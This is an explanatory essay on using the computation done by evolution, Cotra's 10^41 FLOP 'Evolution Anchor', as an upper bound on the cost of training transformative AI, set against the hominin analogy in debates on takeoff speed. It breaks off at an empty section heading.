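# Evolution as a compute estimate in AI forecasting: from analogy for a sudden jump to upper bound on training cost

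## What the evolution estimate is and what it was built to do

The evolution estimate is a figure for how much computation it might take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning an AI system as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster adds up the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals, from the first creatures with neurons to modern humans, and uses the total as a guide to how much computation it would take to produce a general intelligence artificially. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) put the total at about 10^41 arithmetic operations and called the hypothesis that training would take about that much computation the "Evolution Anchor". Most people who cite the figure now use it as a rough upper bound.

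### Counting computation

A computer running a neural network mostly adds and multiplies decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Here, FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures a rate. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. Some older papers write FLOPS for the rate, which has caused confusion.

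Because these quantities are so large and uncertain, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's evolutionary total of 10^41 FLOP is 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 and a little over 14 above Grok 4. A single machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, her central estimate for the speed of a human brain, would need more than 200 million times the present age of the universe to perform that much computation.

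All of these totals refer to training. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer gives the network a task, checks the result, nudges the parameters towards values that would have done better, and repeats this millions or billions of times. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, describes this as a massive amount of trial and error. Using the finished model on one task takes far less computation, because training involves running the model on every example.

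Earlier forecasters had mostly looked at the computing power needed to run a mind. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra recalled a tradition from the 1990s, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, of estimating how powerful the brain is as a computer and expecting human-level AI once a machine of that power became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this left out a large part of the computation required, because someone with a computer fast enough to run a human brain still has to find the program to run on it. The evolution estimate is one attempt to calculate how much computation that search would take.

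### Natural selection as a search

When Cotra wrote, natural selection was the only known process that had produced minds able to do science or run an economy. It works in a loop that resembles training. Mutation and recombination vary the genomes that guide the growth of animals' nervous systems. Variants that lead to more offspring spread, and the next generation starts from them. Epoch AI's visual guide to Cotra's report describes evolution as a very big search over possible neural architectures that eventually stumbled on the human brain. Cotra suggested that, in machine learning terms, an animal's whole life amounts to one data point, because years of behaviour yield a single piece of feedback on whether it reproduced.

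Evolution produced a brain that can learn but starts with very little of what an adult knows. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Cotra described evolution's product to Filan as "the baby's learning and development algorithm". The computation that "trained" the human brain can therefore be counted in two ways. Counting from birth to adulthood gives about 10^24 FLOP, but leaves out the evolution of the brain's ability to learn. Counting from the first neurons includes that evolution and gives 10^41 FLOP. An AI developer would presumably need an amount between the two, depending on how much of evolution's work engineers can replace with their own understanding.

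The word "trained" is loose here, because natural selection was not aiming at intelligence or any other target, and most lineages never acquired much intelligence. The argument relies only on the weaker claim that blind variation and selection at this scale produced a human brain, which makes the scale some evidence of how hard such a brain is to find.

### The 2020 report

Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. It became Coefficient Giving in 2025, as its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains. METR, which evaluates AI models, now lists Cotra among its technical staff. Open Philanthropy was concerned with transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra defined this more precisely in terms of growth, with the world economy doubling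 about every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five, as it does now. The definition leaves open whether the software has feelings and whether it is one program or many.

That is too vague to calculate with, so Cotra narrowed it to a "transformative model", a single trained network that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. She then asked in what year an AI project might be able to afford the computation to train one. She did not expect events to follow this path exactly. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy sooner, and a shortage of suitable data or training environments might cause a delay even after the computation became affordable.

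The forecast was meant to inform Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. In 2016 Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague there, had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and the organisation wanted to know whether there was a good case for something like that. If there was, it would put more money into AI relative to other causes, and could bet on particular institutions and techniques. Cotra told Filan that if the investigation had found no plausible story for transformative AI in the next thirty years, slower work such as programmes for high-school students would have looked better. She also hoped to fill a gap in the debate. People tended to expect human-level AI either any day or in about seventy years, and she thought the evidence justified neither view.

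Cotra measured computation, rather than extrapolating from what AI systems can do, because people don't agree on what to plot. She had heard some argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and so had a thousand years to go, and others argue that vision, hearing, motor control and language were all solved and only needed to be combined. Computation has a unit, and it has also mattered in practice. Epoch AI points out that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers got access to more computing power. But Karnofsky conceded in a follow-up essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that Cotra's framework treats computation as the only major obstacle, and that it probably isn't.

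Cotra released the report as a draft, in four linked documents that run to more than 200 pages with their appendices. She credited discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but took sole responsibility for the conclusions and stated that the draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. When she posted it online for comment as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share key graphics on social media. Alexander judged that it became the landmark forecast of its kind in the early 2020s. The evolution figure was among the report's rougher parts, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on that hypothesis than on any of the others.

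### The six anchors

Cotra first estimated how much computation researchers would need to build a transformative model using only the methods of 2020, and then how soon a developer could pay for it. The date depends on the price of computing, how much developers are willing to spend, and algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Forecasters often account for algorithmic progress by using effective compute, which is physical training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

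For the first half, she had no transformative model to measure, so she took six quantities from biology, or "anchors", and worked out what each would imply. The table lists her median for each, in ascending order.

| Anchor | Guide to the cost of training | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes from birth to about age 32 | 10^27, or 10^28 after an adjustment |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
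| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 |

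Some of these medians are far from what the biology alone would suggest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra set the lifetime median a thousand times higher. She did so because existing models needed far more experience than a person does to learn a task, and because human artefacts usually take more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She then gave less weight to amounts of computation that some company could already have bought, since that company would have built a transformative model if they were enough. This raised the median again, to 10^28.

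The neural network anchors work differently. They start from the size of the model, and Cotra computed them from a product:

training FLOP = F × H × N

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put F at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. N is the number of data points, which grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word in a sentence, and might be a year for running a research project. Cotra's typical values for the short, medium and long horizons were about half a minute, nine hours and a year. Each is roughly a thousand times the one before, which accounts for most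 of the gap between the three medians. The genome anchor multiplies the same three quantities, but with a horizon of years and far fewer parameters, so it needs far less data.

The median of the evolution anchor is the total computation nervous systems have performed since neurons appeared, calculated by multiplying that time span by an estimate of how much computation all living nervous systems performed per second. It involves no assumption about the size of the model. The anchor rests on the pessimistic view that human-designed methods save almost nothing compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive nerve net. Cotra doubted this view, and Karnofsky called the analysis "very conservative", since machine learning makes progress much faster than trial and error by natural selection.

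The figure is useful as a limit because it is pessimistic. If evolution produced intelligence with 10^41 FLOP and no foresight, engineers should be able to do it with that much or less. Cotra gave about a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods, provided that developers also had the data and training environments they needed. Because of the other 10%, the figure is only a soft upper bound, meaning that the true requirement is probably lower but could be higher. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using the figure as an actual upper bound, because the training environments it calls for could take much more compute to run than the ones AI developers use now.

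### From animal brains to a forecast

People who forecast AI also argue about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff can be slow or fast, and it can be smooth or include a discontinuity, which is a sudden jump well above the earlier trend. Cotra gives the example of world economic growth going from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through the rates in between, which would be a discontinuity. Growth that climbed through 5, 10 and 20% within a few years would be fast but continuous.

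A forecaster has to take several steps to get from evolutionary history to a date, and then to a view of takeoff. The first is to decide what human evolution is evidence of, since some writers have used it as an analogy for a sudden jump in AI ability without putting a number on it. A forecaster who uses it to estimate training compute must then count the computation in animal brains and decide whether to include bodies, environments and the range of designs open to evolution. The total may also need correcting for a selection effect, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so Earth's history may make intelligence look easier to evolve than it was. The forecaster can then judge whether the corrected figure is an upper bound, and combine it with trends in price, spending and algorithms to get a date. The last step is to ask whether a limit on training compute implies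 anything about how quickly or smoothly AI would move past human ability.

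## Choosing what to infer from evolution: a sudden jump, proof of possibility, or a cost

Writers on AI have drawn at least three conclusions from the evolution of human intelligence. The oldest is that engineers can build a comparable mind. Another is that AI may improve very suddenly, as human ability seems to have done, and a third is that training a general intelligence should take no more than some amount of computation. These conclusions rest on different premises, so someone can accept one without the others.

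### Proof of possibility

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared artificial intelligence with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and Moravec thought animals showed the same about intelligence. He relied on the general premise that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult.

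Moravec also thought that intelligence had evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was something like a hydra, with a primitive nerve net. The octopus brain forms a ring around the oesophagus, yet Moravec described a film in which an octopus works out how to uncork a sunken fishbowl and eats the lobster inside. He reported that crows can take in up to seven objects without counting, compared with three or four for people, and that birds do some of their most advanced learning with forebrain regions that mammals lack. If separate lineages arrived at clever behaviour with different brains, it probably doesn't depend on one rare accident. This is weaker evidence about human intelligence, because only one lineage has produced science, whereas flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats.

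Moravec added that engineers had far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of their first success, but that depends on the measure. AI Impacts (2020) compared distance travelled per unit of energy and put the monarch butterfly at 100,000 to 600,000 metres per kilojoule and the best aircraft, a solar-powered Airbus, at 1,490. The group called this weak evidence because it had few examples and nobody had designed the aircraft purely for efficiency. Still, the comparison suggests caution in using the analogy to estimate how much compute AI would need, because engineers can match what an animal does, and in some ways do it better, while using far more resources.

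Proof of possibility doesn't supply a date, and Moravec based his on hardware. He estimated that the computers of the time were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as vision, and thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which responds to a related paper and is filed under the initials JMC, argues that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas then current. It also suggests that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. On that view, the obstacle was a shortage of ideas, so counting operations would not show how far away AI was.

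In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the possibility argument into numbered steps, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reproduced. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, and did so mechanically, without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

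Most of the dispute is about step 2. Chalmers argued that evolution has no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to achieve the same result much faster. He was cautious about how much faster, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. He also accepted that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had needed enormous luck.

Shulman and Bostrom also noticed that step 2 assumes engineers are good at finding new solutions. Evolutionary history isn't evidence for this, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. Someone optimistic enough about engineers would expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, and so wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

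### The hominin analogy

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. The two species still have much of their brain anatomy in common, but only one of them has been to the Moon. According to the hominin analogy, AI could make a similar leap after modest changes to its design. ("Hominins" are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.)

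In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated, in a series of blog posts, whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "go foom". The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky's post "Surprised by Brains" is an imaginary conversation between two observers who have watched evolution from the beginning but have never seen an intelligent creature. The Believer predicts that brains with language will be able to design complex machinery within millennia, or even centuries. The Skeptic objects that finding better designs has always taken millions of years. The Skeptic also argues that hominids share 95% of their genome with chimpanzees, so chimpanzees ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas.

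The reader knows that the Skeptic is wrong, but the Believer can't explain why. He offers several guesses, including a feedback loop in a brain powerful enough to control itself, and a threshold at which a single missing gear makes the difference between walking and flying. The dialogue makes a good case against extrapolating from past rates of change, but it leaves the cause of the jump open, so it can't establish that AI development will involve the same cause.

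Hanson took Yudkowsky to believe that innovations matter most when they change the process of improvement itself, and he derived a prediction he could check against history. The biggest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. In "Observing Optimization", Yudkowsky replied that the link between improvement and visible growth was too loose for such a test. For example, a new kind of wolf that was 20% better at hunting but used 10% more energy could replace the old kind while leaving fewer wolves overall. Hanson answered that if the theory had no useful connection to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data for it. Yudkowsky thought he could manage with rough evidence because he was asking a rough question about whether the curves fell within the narrow range that would produce a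 smooth takeoff.

In a comment on "Surprised by Brains", Hanson accepted that protohumans had stumbled on "key brain innovations", which could not pass to chimpanzees because useful genes rarely cross between species. Among humans, he wrote, innovations also spread through imitation and communication, which has limited how far the first people to have one could get ahead. Earlier in the debate he had made a similar point about farming and industry, whose gains were less concentrated than those of some earlier transitions, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs were trading improved cortical algorithms with one another, a person couldn't simply install one. Hanson asked why other AIs wouldn't soon pick up such an algorithm. His argument was therefore mostly about whether one AI would leave the others behind, and it is compatible with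 many AIs leaping ahead together.

### Brain size, selection and returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the analogy in terms of returns, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains from extra effort spent on improving it. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought better algorithms accounted for most of the difference in ability. He reasoned that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so enlargement alone would have taken much less time.

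The growth in hominin brain size is still evidence about the value of extra thinking. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little further advantage, the brain should then shrink, saving energy. But hominin brains grew, so extra thinking must have been worth the additional energy. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may spend more on it in total. Yudkowsky conceded that the argument shows the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size. The difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies may have limited brain growth. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that there has been no strong recent selection for size alone.

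He also found no sign in the fossil record that each new improvement took much longer than the one before. If later improvements had been far harder to find, other species should have had time to nearly catch up. He observed that none of the millions of poisonous species has left all the others behind.

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger. If hominins competed with each other mainly by using their brains, the past two million years could have involved as much selection for intelligence as all the previous history of animals. The fast rise would then reflect a great deal of selection rather than high returns on each bit of it. Yudkowsky agreed that selection had probably intensified, but argued that this couldn't conceal steeply diminishing returns. In a standard model, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading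 through the whole population. If it succeeds, the time it takes is roughly:

generations = 2 × ln(N) / s

Here N is the size of the population. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to every member, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if later mutations had brought much smaller benefits, most of them would never have spread.

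This reply is fair about fitness, but a large gain in fitness can reflect only a small gain in problem-solving ability. Yudkowsky himself gave the example of runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. A tiny mental advantage then brings many more offspring, although it would be of little use to an AI working on a scientific problem.

Yudkowsky extended the argument from hominins to AI by adding feedback. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout mammalian evolution, whereas an AI that improves itself also gets better at making improvements. A toy calculation shows the difference. Suppose a mind's intelligence is proportional to the total optimisation that has gone into it. If natural selection adds optimisation at a constant rate, intelligence grows linearly. If the mind does the optimising itself, at a rate proportional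 to its own intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. But if intelligence rises only with the square root of total optimisation, the same feedback produces linear growth again. The argument for an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on returns not diminishing much. Even if growth is exponential, we can't infer from the fossil record whether an AI's intelligence would double in a day or in a decade.

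### Culture as a one-time gain

Perhaps humans mainly gained the ability to pass knowledge on. Moravec had already suggested that modern humans might not be the most intelligent animals individually, and that they stood out because cultural evolution had affected them the most. If so, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from crossing a threshold that a species crosses once. AI systems that learn from human writing start past that threshold and may have no comparable jump left to make.

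Yudkowsky took this objection seriously and considered arguments on both sides. A chimpanzee that could receive skills directly from other chimpanzees would probably still never understand linear algebra, so individual brains must matter too. Humans might also be only 1% of the way across the threshold, since AIs could copy whole skills from one mind to another. But going from no sharing to a little might bring most of the benefit. If so, it is odd that the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing did. He reached no firm conclusion about how much credit culture deserves.

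Research on human evolution doesn't settle the question either. Stout and Hecht (2017) found it puzzling that more species haven't adopted cumulative culture, given its obvious benefits, and noted that evolutionary biology's comparative methods are poorly suited to explaining a unique event. In their account, human technology grew out of abilities that primates share, such as hand-eye coordination. That makes it hard to treat culture and the brain as rival explanations. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* adds that humans have evolved genetically for around ten thousand generations in conditions shaped by culture. A trait that is exceptional in modern humans, such as children's capacity to absorb knowledge, may therefore be a result of the human rise rather than its cause.

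In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope makes a more recent version of the culture argument. He describes evolution as an outer process that searches over learners. Each animal starts learning from scratch, goes through billions of learning steps, and dies before the outer process takes a single step, so almost everything it learned is lost. When culture allowed each generation to build on what the last had learned, progress was bound to speed up sharply. Pope argues that developers don't train AI in this wasteful way, so removing the waste can't produce the same jump. If he is right, the human leap came from a peculiarity of biological inheritance and is weak evidence about how intelligence responds to better brain design.

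### What evolution was selecting for

Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writes that Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson. In his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano raised an objection that doesn't depend on culture. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology, but that natural selection had not been selecting for those abilities. A process can make steady progress on what it selects for while other abilities change abruptly. Once selection began to favour skills that happened to help with technology, those skills improved fast. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so usefulness should improve more smoothly. This became known as the *Changing selection pressures argument*, the name the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave it in 2020.

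Yudkowsky first responded in 2018 that he couldn't see how the fact that evolution hadn't selected for scientific ability answered the point that hominins got better at science so quickly. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, he argued that natural selection had favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit other humans, and that the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. He concluded that there must be fairly small changes to a chimpanzee-like brain that open up a huge range of new abilities at once. He saw this as a fact about the possible designs for a mind, which would hold whatever evolution had been selecting for. He conceded that the path to general ability should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for it.

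In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examined the dispute and was surprised that such an influential argument had received so little scrutiny. He also pointed out that Christiano's continuous takeoff would still be much faster than any mainstream view allowed. A comment on another of Ngo's posts, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, addresses the central disagreement more directly. The commenter argued that such simple changes very probably existed, because otherwise it is hard to see how humans evolved. The important question is whether human engineers would overlook the equivalent changes to their AI systems.

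Christiano's objection is strong if developers can find such improvements by looking for them. It is weaker if an improvement brings little benefit until several parts are in place, because developers could then miss it for years despite wanting what it offers. The history of hominins suggests that powerful, compact improvements exist. But because evolution wasn't looking for them, we can't infer from that history how hard they are to find for someone who is.

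### Evolution as a cost

Shulman and Bostrom cite two early attempts to measure the resources that evolution had used. In 2004 Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures had ever lived. He wanted to show that evolution couldn't have worked by brute force, trying genomes at random until it found good ones. A stretch of only 70 DNA letters has more than 10^42 possible sequences, which exceeds even his highest estimate of the number of creatures. In 2008 Shane Legg argued that engineers could repeat the relevant part of evolution with much less time and computation, because nervous systems are less than a billion years old. He acknowledged that evolution's full resources were far out of reach.

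Shulman and Bostrom explained why anyone interested in AI might need such a count. They divided the possibility argument into two versions. In the "argument from problem difficulty", the success of a blind process suggests that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find, so engineers should be able to find it by some method. This version requires no calculation, but it depends on independent grounds for confidence in engineers. In the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", engineers repeat the search itself by varying and selecting programs on a fast enough computer. This version relies much less on human ingenuity, but it works only if computers will be fast enough before long, and judging that requires an estimate of how much computation the search would take.

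Both versions also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. This assumption is hard to verify, because any species that asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if it is true, Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computation required weakened the simplest form of the evolutionary-algorithms argument. They concluded that another century of progress in chips would not be enough to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, unless engineers could make the search much more efficient.

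They expected AI to need much less compute than evolution did, partly because evolution was not aimed at intelligence. Much of its selection went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, which engineers could skip. Christiano later used the same fact against the hominin analogy. Because developers do aim at useful intelligence, the fact weakens the inference that AI will make a sudden jump, but strengthens the claim that AI should need less compute than evolution did.

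Shulman and Bostrom had used the total to ask whether computers would soon be able to repeat evolution. In 2020 Cotra used it as a possible estimate of the compute needed to train a model, whether or not the developer uses evolutionary algorithms. She took the quantity from the evolutionary-algorithms argument, but reading it as an upper bound also requires the idea behind the problem-difficulty argument, that engineers should do at least as well as a blind process. That assumption needs support, because engineers have matched many evolved abilities without matching their efficiency, as in AI Impacts' butterfly example.

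### From a shape to a quantity

The hominin analogy and the compute estimate use different parts of evolutionary history. Yudkowsky's evidence comes mainly from the last few million years, when the human line pulled away from the other apes. The compute estimate covers roughly 600 million years, beginning with the first neurons, and the six million years since the split from chimpanzees are 1% of that. If animal brains performed about the same amount of computation every year, leaving out those six million years would only lower a total of 10^41 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^40.

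The analogy also suggests a pattern of slow progress followed by a steep rise, while the estimate gives an amount of computation, and neither implies the other. A search that took 10^41 FLOP could have produced intelligence gradually or mostly at the end, and a sudden rise in human ability would be just as sudden if the total were a thousand times larger.

Yudkowsky encountered this difference when comparing evolution's difficulties with those of engineers. He argued that engineers should find each stage no harder than natural selection did, apart from evolution's long head start. But he saw that this doesn't determine how long each stage would take them relative to the others. Suppose AI took eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative, and another ninety to reach the level of modern humans. Engineers could have found both stages easier than evolution did,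 yet there would have been no sudden jump. Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if this happened, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to modern humans, and he saw no reason for engineers to face the opposite pattern. An upper bound on training cost assumes only that engineers do no worse than evolution overall, while the hominin analogy also assumes that their difficulties are spread over the stages in a similar way.

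Researchers pursued the loose analogy and the more careful calculation side by side, and some of them worked on both. Baum published his count four years before Yudkowsky and Hanson debated, and Legg made his argument in the year of the debate. Shulman contributed guest posts to that debate before he and Bostrom wrote their paper examining the possibility argument of Moravec and Chalmers. Christiano published his objection to the hominin analogy in 2018 and later advised Cotra on her report. Ngo was still examining that objection in 2020, the year the report came out. In 2021, after Christiano and Yudkowsky's exchange on takeoff, Cotra joined them to discuss AI forecasting.

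By 2013 Yudkowsky had cited Shulman and Bostrom's paper for its analysis of luck, but he still thought it pointless to forecast AI by adding up computing power, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can achieve. "There is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed," he wrote. Cotra's method lowers the threshold as algorithms improve, but a forecaster still needs a starting figure.

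## Counting the computation done by animal brains

Cotra derives her starting figure, 10^41 FLOP, in about a page of her report. Other writers have counted different animals or based their estimates on sunlight, and their published figures range from 10^31 to 10^70. Some of that range reflects uncertainty about biology, but much of it comes from differences in what people counted, and some comes from arithmetic errors.

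### Cotra's calculation

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumed that nervous systems are about as old as the animal kingdom. TimeTree, an online database of when groups of organisms diverged, dates the origin of animals to about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. The rounding roughly halves the answer, which hardly matters when other inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

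For the computation performed each second, she used nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms that includes the laboratory animal *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time, and she took the middle of that range. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, or a little over one operation per synapse per second. The calculation is then:

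10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Elsewhere in the report, Cotra puts the rate at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s and the period at about a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, which also gives a total of about 10^41 FLOP.

For comparison, she estimated that about 7 billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, performed a total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes. So animals with very few neurons and animals with the largest brains seem to contribute similar amounts of computation today. Over the whole of evolution, small animals contributed much more, because the human population was tiny until recently, while the number of worm-sized animals has probably stayed about the same.

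By a rough calculation, humans add little to the total. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before farming at fewer than 10 million. That many human brains perform at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' rate. At that rate, over 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, they would add about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total.

Cotra's total of 10^41 is the middle of a very broad range of guesses. She varied the time span, the worm's computation, the population size and how well artificial networks compare with brains. She then multiplied the result by a second distribution, centred on no change, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards smaller amounts.

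She also named two things that the count might leave out. Evolution had to produce the precursors of neurons before it could produce neurons, and for early animals with only a few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She did not correct for either omission, but as "an easy fudge" to make up for them, she chose not to lower the figure to account for ways engineers could improve on natural selection.

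### Whose brains to count

Cotra's wording doesn't quite match her numbers. She writes about the "average ancestor" and how much computation "our ancestors" performed, but her figure of 10^21 is the number of nematodes alive today, and nematodes are not human ancestors. She estimated the computation done by all animals, using nematodes as a proxy for the rest.

Counting only ancestral species would give a far smaller total. The count would naturally include every member of those species, even those that died young or left no descendants, because a search also uses computation on the candidates it rejects. Nobody knows how large those populations were, but the total is proportional to their size. If our worm-sized ancestors belonged to species with 10^12 members, a number chosen only for illustration, their part of the total would fall by nine orders of magnitude, to 10^32 FLOP. Later ancestors,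 with their larger brains, would then account for most of the computation.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a condensed version of Cotra's argument, makes a rough estimate by multiplying the number of generations by the population size and counting each individual as one human lifetime of computation, about 10^24 FLOP. A thousand generations of 10,000 individuals, which it compares to recent history, come to 10^31 FLOP. It uses 100,000 generations of a million individuals for the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, which gives 10^35 FLOP, and a million generations of a billion individuals for mammals, which gives 10^39 FLOP.

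The post's published estimates are higher than these. It gives a range of 10^39 to 10^43 for mammals, but its inputs imply a range centered on 10^39, and its other two ranges are also about 100 times too high. The mammal estimate also assumes that every shrew-sized ancestor had a human brain and lifespan, which makes the total too large. But it assumes only a million generations, which makes the total too small, because each generation would have to last 200 years to cover the 200 million years of mammalian history.

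Counting every animal is the more cautious choice for a forecaster who wants a figure that the true requirement is unlikely to exceed. Anyone rerunning evolution from the beginning would not know which lineage would become intelligent, and would have to run many that never did. Other species also shaped our ancestors by eating them, infecting them and competing with them. But today's soil worms have contributed nothing to the human genome since their ancestors and ours separated more than 500 million years ago. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, who was working out how much detail a simulated Earth would need, also doubted that the worms mattered much.

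### Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count

Shulman and Bostrom had arrived at a similar quantity eight years before Cotra by counting neurons. They considered counting organisms, but the numbers vary enormously with the type of organism. The world contains about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes, 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. They also pointed out that evolutionary algorithms usually use most of their computation to test new variants, not to generate them. A test of intelligence would plausibly involve simulating how each creature's brain develops, learns and thinks, so the number of neurons is a better guide to the computation required than the number of creatures.

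They started with insects, which dominate animal life on land. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To be on the high side, they gave every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

They multiplied this by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which made 10^25 neurons alive at any time.

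Next they needed to know how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron in real time. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Models that divide the neuron into many compartments add another three or four orders of magnitude, for a total of up to about 10^10 FLOP/s. A model that treats groups of neurons as a unit could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model, or as little as about 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

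Finally, they imagined running a billion years of evolution in a single year, which means running it a billion times faster than it happened. They concluded that this would take a computer with a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs:

10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s

The lower end, 10^31, does not seem to follow from the same multiplication, which gives 10^34 at 1 FLOP/s per neuron, the least demanding model considered. Reaching 10^31 would require 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron.

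The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress in chips would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they estimated that computers had been gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. At that pace, a century would add fifteen orders of magnitude and bring the fastest machine almost exactly to 10^31 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

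### Rates and totals

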